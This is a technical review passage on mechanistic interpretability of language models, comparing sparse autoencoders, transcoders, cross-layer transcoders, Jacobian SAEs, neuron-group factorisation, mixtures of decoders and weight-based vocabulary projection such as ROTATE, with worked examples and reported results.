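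In a 2025 paper that Gerasimov and colleagues cite, Cho and colleagues report that SAEs agree better across seeds when they train on text that the model itself generated. They argue that the text normally used is partly unfamiliar to the model. This is a problem with the sample of activations, so better text may reduce it without using the weights.

### Splitting and absorption

Enlarging the dictionary changes the latents too. Paulo and Belrose describe two effects from earlier research. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a large SAE replace one broad latent in a small SAE. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but no longer activates in some of the cases it should cover. For example, if an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion", the first may not activate on "lion".

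Absorption happens for the same reason as the red squares in the Apollo post. If the "lion" latent includes the direction for the initial L as well as the one for the animal, it can reconstruct the activation alone, at a lower sparsity penalty than two separate latents. Training therefore favors an L latent that doesn't fire on "lion", so a researcher who labels that latent "starts with L" will be right about most words but not about that one.

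Absorption and splitting both come from the SAE's training, through the pressure for sparsity and the size of the dictionary. But to judge how much harm they do, you have to look at how later layers use the activations. Absorption hides part of one of the model's features if the model uses the first letter of "lion" separately, for example in spelling, but not if it handles "lion" as a unit. The SAE's loss also gives no natural point at which to stop splitting, because a larger dictionary usually reconstructs the activations better.

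Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features, because absorption gets worse with longer training while the features become more similar across seeds. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, though the available test may not suit SAEs trained on MLPs.

### When one direction dominates

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents matter little on the whole, but the few latents that matter most can be mostly unstable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In five of the ten models they tested, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in a run with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

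The cause is a small number of enormous activations written by early MLP layers, which make attention heads attend to particular tokens. These activations lie almost entirely along one direction, which accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models. An SAE can represent that direction with a single latent, or with several whose perpendicular components cancel. In two dimensions, for example, it can build (1, 0) from the latents (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 0.625. Top-k training doesn't favour the single latent as long as the SAE has latents to spare, so each seed produces a different combination.

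This also explains why the latents look so important. Removing one of the pair leaves (0.5, −0.375), which has a sideways part that the original lacked. Delisle and Tan checked this in four models by removing only the sideways part of each top latent, which reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

A penalty on the latents' strengths favors the single latent, because the pair's strengths total 1.25 while the single latent's strength is 1. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that matched across seeds from 6% to 95%. In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Neither remedy uses the weights of later layers, so this is a fault of SAE training. It is much milder in some published SAEs because their makers rescaled the activations first.

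The dominant direction also inflates the usual measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variance it explains. One SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside the dominant direction. The SAE missed a third of that 0.11%, which probably contains most of the information about the text.

### Easy features take up more room

Measuring quality by explained variance assumes that the parts of the activations that vary most matter most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this assumption in networks where they controlled what each feature was for.

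In the simplest experiment, a small MLP received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to answer two independent questions. The easy question asked for the value of one particular input, and the hard one asked whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new examples. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%.

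Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used both features by pushing the activations along each feature's direction. They could flip every answer to one question without changing any answer to the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller push. When they kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. They had to keep at least four directions for it to beat chance on the hard question.

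This is the most direct evidence that variance is a poor guide to how much a model uses a feature, because the two features were designed to do the same job. Each determined one yes-or-no answer, read from the same layer. The same comparison can't be made in a language model, because nobody knows how much the model uses each feature. The seed and random-baseline experiments show that SAEs can describe activations badly, but in this case even a perfect description of the variance would misrank the features by use.

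Part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features came from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A hard feature can also be represented in more ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features that were rare in the training data also took up less variance, even when the network had learned them as well as common ones.

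The bias doesn't always favor the easy feature. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn, and certain training settings gave the hard feature a slight advantage in MLPs. These exceptions make it harder to predict which features will dominate, but they don't make variance a better measure of how much a network uses a feature.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that SAEs may have the same problem, because their loss gives more weight to features that account for more variance. An SAE that explained 90% of the variance in the small MLP could omit the hard feature. The weights could reveal the omission. If each feature lay along a single direction, the hard feature, with a tenth of the variance, would have a signal about a third as strong, so its output weights would have to be about three times as large for the MLP to answer both questions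 with equal confidence.

### Predicting what a latent will do

The best evidence for SAEs comes from interventions. Researchers have used latents to promote or remove a concept in a model's output, which would be hard if the latents had no connection to the model's computation. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether they could predict such effects for SAEs on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using prompts from eleven tasks.

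They compared predictions based only on observation, meaning how a latent's activation rises and falls with the model's output across many prompts, with predictions based on the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. When removing a single latent had an effect, the gradient-based predictions got its direction right in 91–97% of cases, compared with only 17–35% for the observational ones. The observational predictions can do worse than a coin toss partly because they come from the last token, so they predict no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens.

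In one example, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Removing the latent that an observational method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Removing the latent it ranked 23rd changed the activations much less but raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration. More generally, sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or similar measures.

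These results support the claim that SAEs can find directions with predictable effects on a model. They also support the Apollo post's complaint, because the good predictions use the gradient, which depends on the later layers' weights. Guo and colleagues prove that observation alone can't generally determine the effect of an intervention. Two networks can have the same activations on all ordinary text and still respond differently when their activations are changed in a direction along which that text produces no variation.

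As with steering in the three-neuron network, a predictable effect from editing a latent doesn't show that the latent is one of the model's own features. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, the SAE whose directions had to stay near their random starting points did as well as the fully trained one.

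## Can a sparse autoencoder be trained to respect what the model computes?

Guo and colleagues needed gradients to predict a latent's effect reliably, and they calculated them after training the SAE. Several methods use this kind of information during training. They still learn a dictionary with few active entries, but change what it has to reproduce or how it selects its latents. The four examples of how activations can mislead (ignored patterns in the data, curves, colour and shape, and by-products) can be used to check what each change fixes.

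### Training on the model's output

An end-to-end SAE doesn't have to rebuild the activations at all. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's output, ran the remaining layers, and compared the new next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones, y. They kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only the SAE, with the loss

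$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{y}\,\|\,y) + \phi \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

where φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty and every decoder direction has length 1. To reduce the first term, training passes error signals back through all the later layers, so this SAE, unlike an ordinary one, depends on their weights.

In the three-neuron squaring network, the SAE now only has to get the output y right, and a latent along the output weights, (1, 2, 2), does this with the least strength. When y is 9, it needs a strength of 3, while the ordinary SAE's latent along (3, 2, 1) would need 3.74. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the direction of the output weights, and the SAE leaves out the by-products.

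The problem with colour and shape remains. A single latent for red squares gives the later layers exactly the same activations as separate latents for "red" and "square", so the model's output is the same, and the single latent still has the lower sparsity penalty.

The other two examples improve only partly. Latents for directions that no later layer uses add to the penalty without helping to reproduce the output, so training removes them. But in the network that treats x and y as unrelated, the output depends on both numbers, and latents for stretches of the data's curve can still reproduce the output. Where a network uses a curve, training should at least place more latents on the stretches that affect the output most.

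Braun and colleagues tested the method on the residual stream halfway through GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The table compares three SAEs that raised the model's cross-entropy loss by similar amounts.

| SAE | Active latents per token (L0) | Latents in use overall | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

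The ordinary SAE needed more than twice as many latents per token as the end-to-end one, which suggests that many of the ordinary SAE's latents describe variation with little effect on the output. Its latents were also closer together, a sign of more feature splitting.

However, an SAE trained only to match the model's output may do so through computations that differ from the model's own. The end-to-end SAE changed the activations in later layers much more than the ordinary SAE did, although the predictions were about equally good. Two end-to-end SAEs trained with different seeds also learned quite different latents. Apparently many dictionaries can produce the same output through different computations.

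The SAE in the last row of the table reduces this problem with an extra loss term, the squared error in the activations of every later layer. Its errors in the last layers were close to the ordinary SAE's, and two seeds gave similar latents. In automatic tests, its latents were at least as easy to interpret as ordinary ones. But Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term once again rewards the SAE for representing some patterns that don't matter to the output, because the later activations contain such patterns.

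### Choosing latents by their effect

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep the ordinary reconstruction loss and change which latents a top-k SAE uses. Instead of ranking latents by their strengths zᵢ alone, their gradient SAE keeps the k latents with the largest values of

$$z_i\left(1 + \beta\,\big|\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{model}}\big|\right)$$

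where **d**ᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and the gradient measures how the language model's cross-entropy loss responds to small changes in the activations. Multiplying the latent's strength by the gradient term gives an estimate of how much that loss would change if you switched the latent off.

Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000, so a latent with strength 4 and a gradient term of 0.0001 scores 44, while one with strength 1 and a gradient term of 0.001 scores 101. The weaker latent ranks higher because it matters more to the prediction. Latents outside the top k get no training signal from that token, so the dictionary gradually shifts towards influential directions. Olmo and colleagues found that the effect of moving an activation by a given distance could vary by a factor of 1,000, depending on the direction.

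In GPT-2 small, the gradient SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a top-k SAE and raised the model's loss slightly less. At 32 active latents per token, 34% of its latents were inactive over a test period, compared with 43% for the top-k SAE. The largest difference was in steering. Olmo and colleagues multiplied each latent's direction by the output vocabulary matrix to see which tokens it promotes (vocabulary projection), then pushed the activations along that direction. The probabilities of those tokens rose on average over five times as much as with the top-k SAE, and other tokens changed less.

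Both SAEs had some very effective latents, and the gradient SAE did better mainly because fewer of its latents failed to promote their own tokens. This is good evidence that the selection rule finds influential directions. However, the test may undercount latents that work through later layers, because vocabulary projection skips those layers.

Gradient SAEs only partly fix the problem, because their loss still measures distance between activations. In the squaring network, a gradient SAE could learn the same three latents as an ordinary SAE, since those latents already reduce the error to zero. When there are more candidate latents than can be selected, the selection rule helps with patterns the model ignores by ranking latents with no effect lower, but it does not encourage the SAE to separate colour from shape.

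Olmo and colleagues note that end-to-end latents seem to have weaker effects in steering, and cite a suggestion that end-to-end SAEs exploit activations unlike any the model normally produces. A gradient SAE has less freedom to do this because it keeps the reconstruction loss. But its rule for choosing latents uses the model's loss, which depends on the tokens that actually came next. Which latents are active on a token therefore depends partly on text that the model hasn't read yet.

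### Predicting a layer's output

A transcoder learns from what a layer does to its input. It takes the vector **x** that enters an MLP and predicts the vector that comes out, using a much wider MLP with few active latents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TC}} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The layer's weights influence the transcoder through the outputs it has to predict. The weights of later layers have no influence.

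The main benefit is that researchers can trace how latents in different layers affect each other. An ordinary SAE leaves the MLP's neurons in between, and their response to a change depends on the input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent i in one layer to latent j in a later layer is

$$z_i(\mathbf{x})\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j\big)$$

where **d**ᵢ is the direction that the first latent writes and **e**ⱼ the direction that the second reads. Only the first factor depends on the text. The second is the same for every input, so a researcher can calculate it from weights alone, although these include the transcoder's weights as well as the model's.

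*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* used this to work out what certain latents in GPT-2 small respond to without seeing the text that activates them. One latent received contributions from earlier latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that it marked semicolons between academic citations, and the text that activated it confirmed their guess. In a separate blind comparison on a Pythia model, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

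But a plain transcoder still learns structure in the data that the layer merely passes on, as in the earlier case of an MLP that only rotates a curve. The critics of activation-only methods conceded this when a commenter raised it, and accepted the same point about colour and shape. They think transcoders are a step in the right direction because they use more than one place in the network, but doubt that any existing version handles all the examples.

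A variant called the skip transcoder would solve the problem for the rotation. It adds a matrix S that connects the input directly to the output, so it predicts TC(**x**) + S**x**, and S could perform the whole rotation with no latents active. S would help less with a layer that applies a nonlinear function to x and y separately, because latents would have to compute the nonlinear part and could again follow the curve in the data.

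By-products are less of a problem for a transcoder because it doesn't have to reconstruct the hidden neurons that produce them. In the squaring network, it only has to predict y, though it would still have to combine several latents to do so.

### Latents that copy neurons

Predicting a layer's output more accurately doesn't show that a transcoder computes it the way the layer does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined this for 13 published transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It found that some latents are near copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder directions close to one neuron's input and output weights. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these copies accounted for 58–83% of latent activations but made up a much smaller share of the dictionary.

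They then compared Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so it depends on the layer's weights. In a middle-to-late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron copies alone had the same similarity, while all the other latents together had about 0.05. The other latents were also less stable. Two transcoders with about a million latents each, trained with different seeds, had only 22,000 in common, and nearly half of those were neuron copies.

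Shabalin and Piotrowski also used the MLP's own neurons as the dictionary, keeping only the strongest on each token and training one matrix to correct the result. This reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore seems to improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

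Transcoders did find features that single neurons did not capture. For 76% of the two-word phrases tested, a transcoder had a latent that responded most strongly to that phrase, while almost none of the phrases had such a neuron. When a prompt asked for a translation of the Russian word for "red", the model used three neurons with mixed meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into clearer latents for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features. Their Jacobian test also covers only small changes to the input, so a latent that fails it might still predict larger changes.

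Their results are also relevant to the curve for counting characters. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight latents with a clear peak at some position in the line each followed the response of a single neuron. Each neuron responds to its own stretch of the curve, so here one way of dividing the curve appears to fit the weights better than others.

### One dictionary across layers

Information often stays in the residual stream for many layers, so separate transcoders may learn the same feature again in each of them. Anthropic introduced the cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to an 18-layer language model. Its latents read the stream at one layer and help to predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and every later one:

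$$\widehat{\mathrm{MLP}}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell \to \ell'}\,\mathbf{z}_\ell$$

Here **z** holds the strengths of the latents that read at layer ℓ, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. Eighteen layers need 171 matrices, compared with 18 for ordinary transcoders. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that one latent can then stand for a feature that would otherwise appear as several disconnected ones.

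Researchers replace the MLPs with these predictions and draw a graph of how the latents lead to an answer. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a given prompt, researchers keep the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values and add a correction for the remaining error in each layer. These corrections make the output match the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the latents explain the output. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of Anthropic's paper, reports that the largest cross-layer transcoder agreed with the original model's top prediction on 50% of prompts.

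A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent a computation more easily because its latents can write to later layers. Suppose one MLP computes A and the next computes B from A. Ordinary transcoders need an active latent in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can use one latent that reads the first layer's input and writes A to the first layer's output and B to the second's. This halves the number of active latents but leaves the step from A to B out of the graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that common sparsity penalties can encourage this. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different explanations of the same behaviour.

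Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related sign in two published cross-layer transcoders, where latents that wrote more to later layers tended to look less like any neuron. The extra freedom also doesn't always improve accuracy. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar performance from the two designs in an image model. For the four examples, a cross-layer transcoder has the same weaknesses as an ordinary one, because a pattern is just as easy to predict when several layers pass it on as when one layer does.

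### Sparse links between latents

Even if the latents before and after an MLP are sparse, each output latent might depend on all the active input latents. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore train two top-k SAEs together, one on the MLP's input **x** and one on its output **y**, and penalize the links between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

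The entry Jᵢⱼ measures how much output latent i changes when input latent j changes slightly. For a standard MLP and the latents active on a given token, the chain rule gives

$$J = E_y\,W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma')\,W_1\,D_x$$

where D_x holds the input latents' decoder directions, E_y holds the output latents' encoder directions, and σ′ is the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function. The MLP's weight matrices W₁ and W₂ appear directly in the penalty, so training adjusts both dictionaries to suit them.

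With 32,000 latents on each side, J would have about a billion entries per token. But only k latents are active on each side, so Farnik and colleagues need just k × k entries, or 1,024 when k is 32. In Pythia-410M, their method gave far fewer large entries than a pair of ordinary SAEs, with only slightly worse reconstructions and similar interpretability scores.

They also tried a model with random weights, the control that automatic explanation scores had failed. The links were much sparser in the trained model, and the new penalty made a bigger difference there. The sparsity therefore reflects, at least in part, something the model learned.

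A Jacobian describes only small changes, so a link that seems absent might appear when the change is larger. Farnik and colleagues tested this by reducing an input latent's strength by 1, where a typical strength was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs of input and output latents, the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent. This makes the links more trustworthy. However, the method so far handles only one MLP at a time, and only MLPs of the older, ungated kind.

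Sparse links don't guarantee the right features, however. Suppose an MLP maps a "red" direction to an output direction **p** and a "square" direction to **q**, where all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Separate latents for red and square give two links of strength 1, for a total of 2. A single input latent for red squares, linked to a single output latent for **p** + **q**, gives a total of only 1. The penalty therefore favours the combination, although the layer treats the two properties separately. Similarly, if a layer only rotates a curve, latents that each cover one stretch of it have very sparse links, because each stretch maps to the same stretch after the rotation. The method does avoid by-products inside the MLP, since neither SAE has to represent the MLP's hidden neurons.

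Farnik and colleagues think transcoders provide different information from their own method. A transcoder latent indicates that the MLP performs some computation related to a concept, while the links in their method indicate which input latents the MLP used to compute an output latent. They don't yet know of a meaningful way to compare the two methods numerically.

### Groups of the model's own neurons

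Another approach is to build features out of the neurons the model already has. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, record an MLP's hidden activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then approximate it as a product:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of Z describes a feature as a combination of neurons, and Y gives the amount of each feature on each token. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation because the entries of Y can't be negative, while those of Z can have either sign. Features can therefore only add to each other. The algorithm improves Z and Y in turn and keeps only the largest entries in each column of Z, so that each feature uses a small group of neurons. Multiplying a column of Z by the MLP's output matrix gives the direction that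 the feature writes to the residual stream.

The method uses the output weights only in that last step. Changing them wouldn't change A, and therefore wouldn't change Z, so the method doesn't remove by-products. It also can't discard a pattern in the neurons' activations that later layers don't use, or identify which stretches of a curve those layers use.

The method can handle colour and shape better because it limits the number of neurons per feature instead of the number of features per token. Suppose a layer has four neurons, one each for red, blue, square and circle. If each feature may use only one neuron, an exact factorisation must keep colour and shape separate, because a red-square feature would need two neurons. If the layer instead had one neuron for each combination, the factorisation would find the combinations. In both cases, the features match how the layer represents colour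 and shape, though a later layer could still treat these properties differently.

Shafran and colleagues tested 100 features per layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B by amplifying them while the model continued the words "I think that". A second language model judged how clearly the text expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was. The neuron groups scored higher than SAE latents in every layer tested. They often matched or beat directions made by subtracting the average activations on neutral sentences from those on sentences about a known concept. But 100 features describe a layer only coarsely, and Shafran and colleagues did not test 500 or more.

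They also found groups of features that share neurons in a systematic way. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons common to all the weekday features raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in the Thursday feature raised "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered five of the other days. The model thus seems to build each day from a part common to all the days and a part specific to that day. An SAE with a separate latent for each day could hide this, because it wouldn't show which neurons the days share.

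### Matrices instead of single directions

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, argue that transcoders lose accuracy because each latent can write in only one direction. With 32 active latents, a transcoder for GPT-2 builds each output from just 32 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Their Mixture of Decoders replaces the single directions with whole matrices, which they call experts:

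$$\mathrm{MxD}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_n a_n(\mathbf{x})\,W_n\,\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad W_n = \mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{c}_n)\,D$$

The vector **h** has as many hidden units as the original MLP, and most of them can be active. Only the expert strengths aₙ are sparse. All the experts share the matrix D, and each multiplies D's output elementwise by its own vector of factors **c**ₙ. Each expert therefore needs only one number of its own per output dimension, so a layer can have tens of thousands of experts. If none of the factors is zero, Wₙ has the same rank as D, so a single expert can write in as many independent directions as D can.

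A Mixture of Decoders is trained to predict the original MLP's output, so the layer's weights influence it in the same way as they influence a transcoder. Oldfield and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B, giving both about the same number of parameters. Replacing an MLP with a Mixture of Decoders damaged the model's predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder at every level of sparsity tested, and it also did better than a skip transcoder. Its experts were about as good as transcoder latents at detecting concepts and steering text.

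One expert in a Mixture of Decoders can transform a whole curve, so there is less need to split the curve into segments. The Mixture of Decoders also doesn't have to reconstruct the MLP's by-products. But how strongly each expert is active can still reflect patterns in the data that the layer doesn't use, and nothing in the loss favours separate experts for colour and shape.

The gain in accuracy also comes with a loss of detail. A researcher might learn when an expert's matrix applies by finding that the expert is active on a certain kind of news story. But to learn what the matrix does, they would still have to interpret thousands of hidden units, which have no sparsity constraint and may be as hard to interpret as the neurons they replaced.

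## Can features be read from the weights without running the model?

Every method in the previous section learned its features from activations on text, even when the model's weights influenced the result. Another approach is to work out what a weight vector does from the model's other weights. In principle, this could reveal a feature that the available text never activates, which a dictionary trained on that text can't contain.

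### From a weight vector to a list of tokens

The simplest version is vocabulary projection, which the steering test for gradient SAEs relied on. Suppose an MLP neuron with output column **w** has activation a, and **o**ₜ is token t's output vector, its row in the output vocabulary matrix. If the later layers leave the neuron's contribution alone, and we ignore the final rescaling step, the neuron changes the score of token t by a times

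$$z_t = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{o}_t$$

The neuron promotes the tokens with the largest values of zₜ and suppresses those with the most negative values. For example, if zₜ is 0.2 for "whale" and the neuron's activation is 10, the score of "whale" rises by 2. This multiplies the probability of "whale" by about seven relative to a token whose score stays the same.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, credit Geva and colleagues with showing in 2022 that a neuron's output column can promote a small set of related tokens. Dar and colleagues then projected many other weights into vocabulary space, including the changes that fine-tuning makes. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that Dar and colleagues could interpret the matrices that read from the residual stream but not the ones that write to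 it. This seems at odds with the 2022 result, because output columns also write to the residual stream. Success may therefore depend on the model and on which vectors researchers project.

Attention heads have no neurons to project, so researchers often use singular vectors instead. A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}$$

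Each part of a weight matrix's singular value decomposition reads one direction, **v**ᵢ, and writes another, **u**ᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. A researcher can project each **u**ᵢ onto the vocabulary. For an attention head, it is natural to decompose the product of the value and output matrices, because they affect the head's output only through that product.

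The drawback is that the **u**'s are always at right angles to each other, while features in superposition are not. Suppose a matrix writes feature **p** for one input and feature **q** for another, equally strongly. The inputs are at right angles, but **p** and **q** are only 60 degrees apart. The singular vectors then point along **p** + **q** and **p** − **q**, with strengths of 1.22 and 0.71, and neither matches a feature.

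### Where the lists go wrong

Vocabulary projection assumes that a direction written in the middle of the network reaches the output unchanged. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains why this assumption often fails. Only the last layers have to use directions that match the output vocabulary. An early layer can store "whale" along any direction, as long as some later layer reads it and writes the output direction for "whale". Projecting the early direction would then give a list of unrelated tokens. In earlier tests on activations, the same projection was unreliable in early layers and failed completely on the BLOOM and OPT model families.

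The Jacobian lens partly fixes this. It measures how a small change at a given layer affects the final residual stream, averaged over ordinary text, and applies the resulting matrix before the projection. But computing that average requires running the model on text.

The projection also leaves out the nonlinearities. An output column shows what a neuron promotes when it is active, but not when it activates. In a gated MLP, the activation is a product of two values computed from the residual stream and can be negative. When it is negative, the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list. Some researchers avoid the problem by building layers whose weights can be analyzed exactly. Some neurons also have roles that aren't tied to particular tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues mention neurons that adjust the model's confidence and others that track position.

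Even when the projection works, a polysemantic neuron gives a mixed list. If a neuron promotes words about riding, words about parenting and several other groups of words, the top of the list may show only the strongest group or a jumble with no clear meaning.

### Separating a neuron's concepts

Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, tries to separate the groups using only the neuron's weight vector and the vocabulary matrix. It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a list of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. For a vocabulary of V tokens, whose scores have mean μ and standard deviation s, the kurtosis is

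$$\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{s}\right)^4 - 3$$

ROTATE subtracts 3 from the kurtosis, which makes the value for a bell curve zero. Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens, and a vector gives one of them a score of 1 and the rest 0. Its kurtosis is 98, which ROTATE would record as 95. A vector that promotes two tokens equally has a kurtosis of 48, which would be recorded as 45, and one that promotes ten equally has a kurtosis of 8, which would be recorded as 5.

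High kurtosis seems to go with neurons that have a single clear meaning. Other researchers had already identified neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B that each promote one concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo. Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked kurtosis during the training of a later OLMo model and found that it rose from about zero. This shows that the pattern is learned, although a low starting value is unsurprising because the vocabulary matrix also starts out random.

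ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector **w** and looks for a nearby vector **v** with higher kurtosis by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{z})\big) + 1 - \cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{v})$$

where **z** now contains the token scores for **v**. The first term rewards a list dominated by a few tokens. The rest penalises **v** for turning away from **w**, since otherwise the search could end at any vector that promotes a single token, whether or not it had anything to do with the neuron. To turn **w** without changing its length, ROTATE learns a vector **h** and reflects **w** in the plane at right angles to it:

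$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{w} - 2\,\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}}\,\mathbf{h}$$

A true rotation needs two reflections, but Avrahamy and colleagues found that the second made almost no difference.

In the 100-token example, suppose the tokens' output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and a neuron promotes tokens A and B equally. With λ at 0.3, one of the values Avrahamy and colleagues tried, the loss is −1.15 for the original vector and −1.08 for a vector that promotes only A. The loss is lowest, at about −1.20, for a vector between these two, roughly 24 degrees from the original. This vector mostly promotes A, with scores of 0.93 for A and 0.36 for B, and its kurtosis is about 73, up from 45. A different random starting **h** could equally well lead to a vector that mostly promotes B.

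Avrahamy and colleagues call each result a vocabulary channel. Without masking, nearly every round of the search finds the same channel again, so after each round ROTATE masks the tokens whose scores are more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. With a limit of four, it would mask A, which is 9.3 standard deviations above the mean, but not B, at 3.5. The next round would then ignore A, and B would stand out. ROTATE also masks "glitch tokens" from the start, because these barely trained tokens have extreme vectors that would skew the search toward them.

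After 50 rounds, the channels together reproduce the neuron's weight vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95. They are also fairly stable across seeds. In four runs on 50 neurons, matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9, whereas most latents in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs failed to match at 0.7. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different matching rules.

ROTATE also finds tokens from far below the top of the neuron's own token list. In a sample of 20 neurons from Gemma 2 2B, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the first 200 places on that list. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that plain projection never reaches. But tokens picked at random would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the list provides little evidence that most of these tokens are related to the neuron. Showing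 that the channels belong to the neuron requires testing how the neuron behaves.

### Does the neuron behave as its channels predict?

Avrahamy and colleagues ran these tests on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They first had a language model describe each channel from its top 50 tokens and from texts that activated the neuron. ROTATE finds the channels without any text, but the descriptions are partly based on activations.

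In the faithfulness test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fitted a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the fitting sentences. In the completeness test, a language model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and five descriptions, one of the neuron's channel closest to that text and four from other neurons. It had to pick the description that came from the neuron.

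The main baseline used published SAEs for the same models. For each neuron, Avrahamy and colleagues took the 15 SAE latents whose directions best matched its weight vector and treated them as the neuron's channels. Each cell of the table gives the share of channels that passed the faithfulness test, followed by the share of texts matched to the right description.

| Source of channels | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
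|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 71% / 55% | 58% / 49% | 46% / 55% | 47% / 60% |
| SAE, same way of writing descriptions | 49% / 40% | 46% / 40% | 34% / 36% | 37% / 42% |
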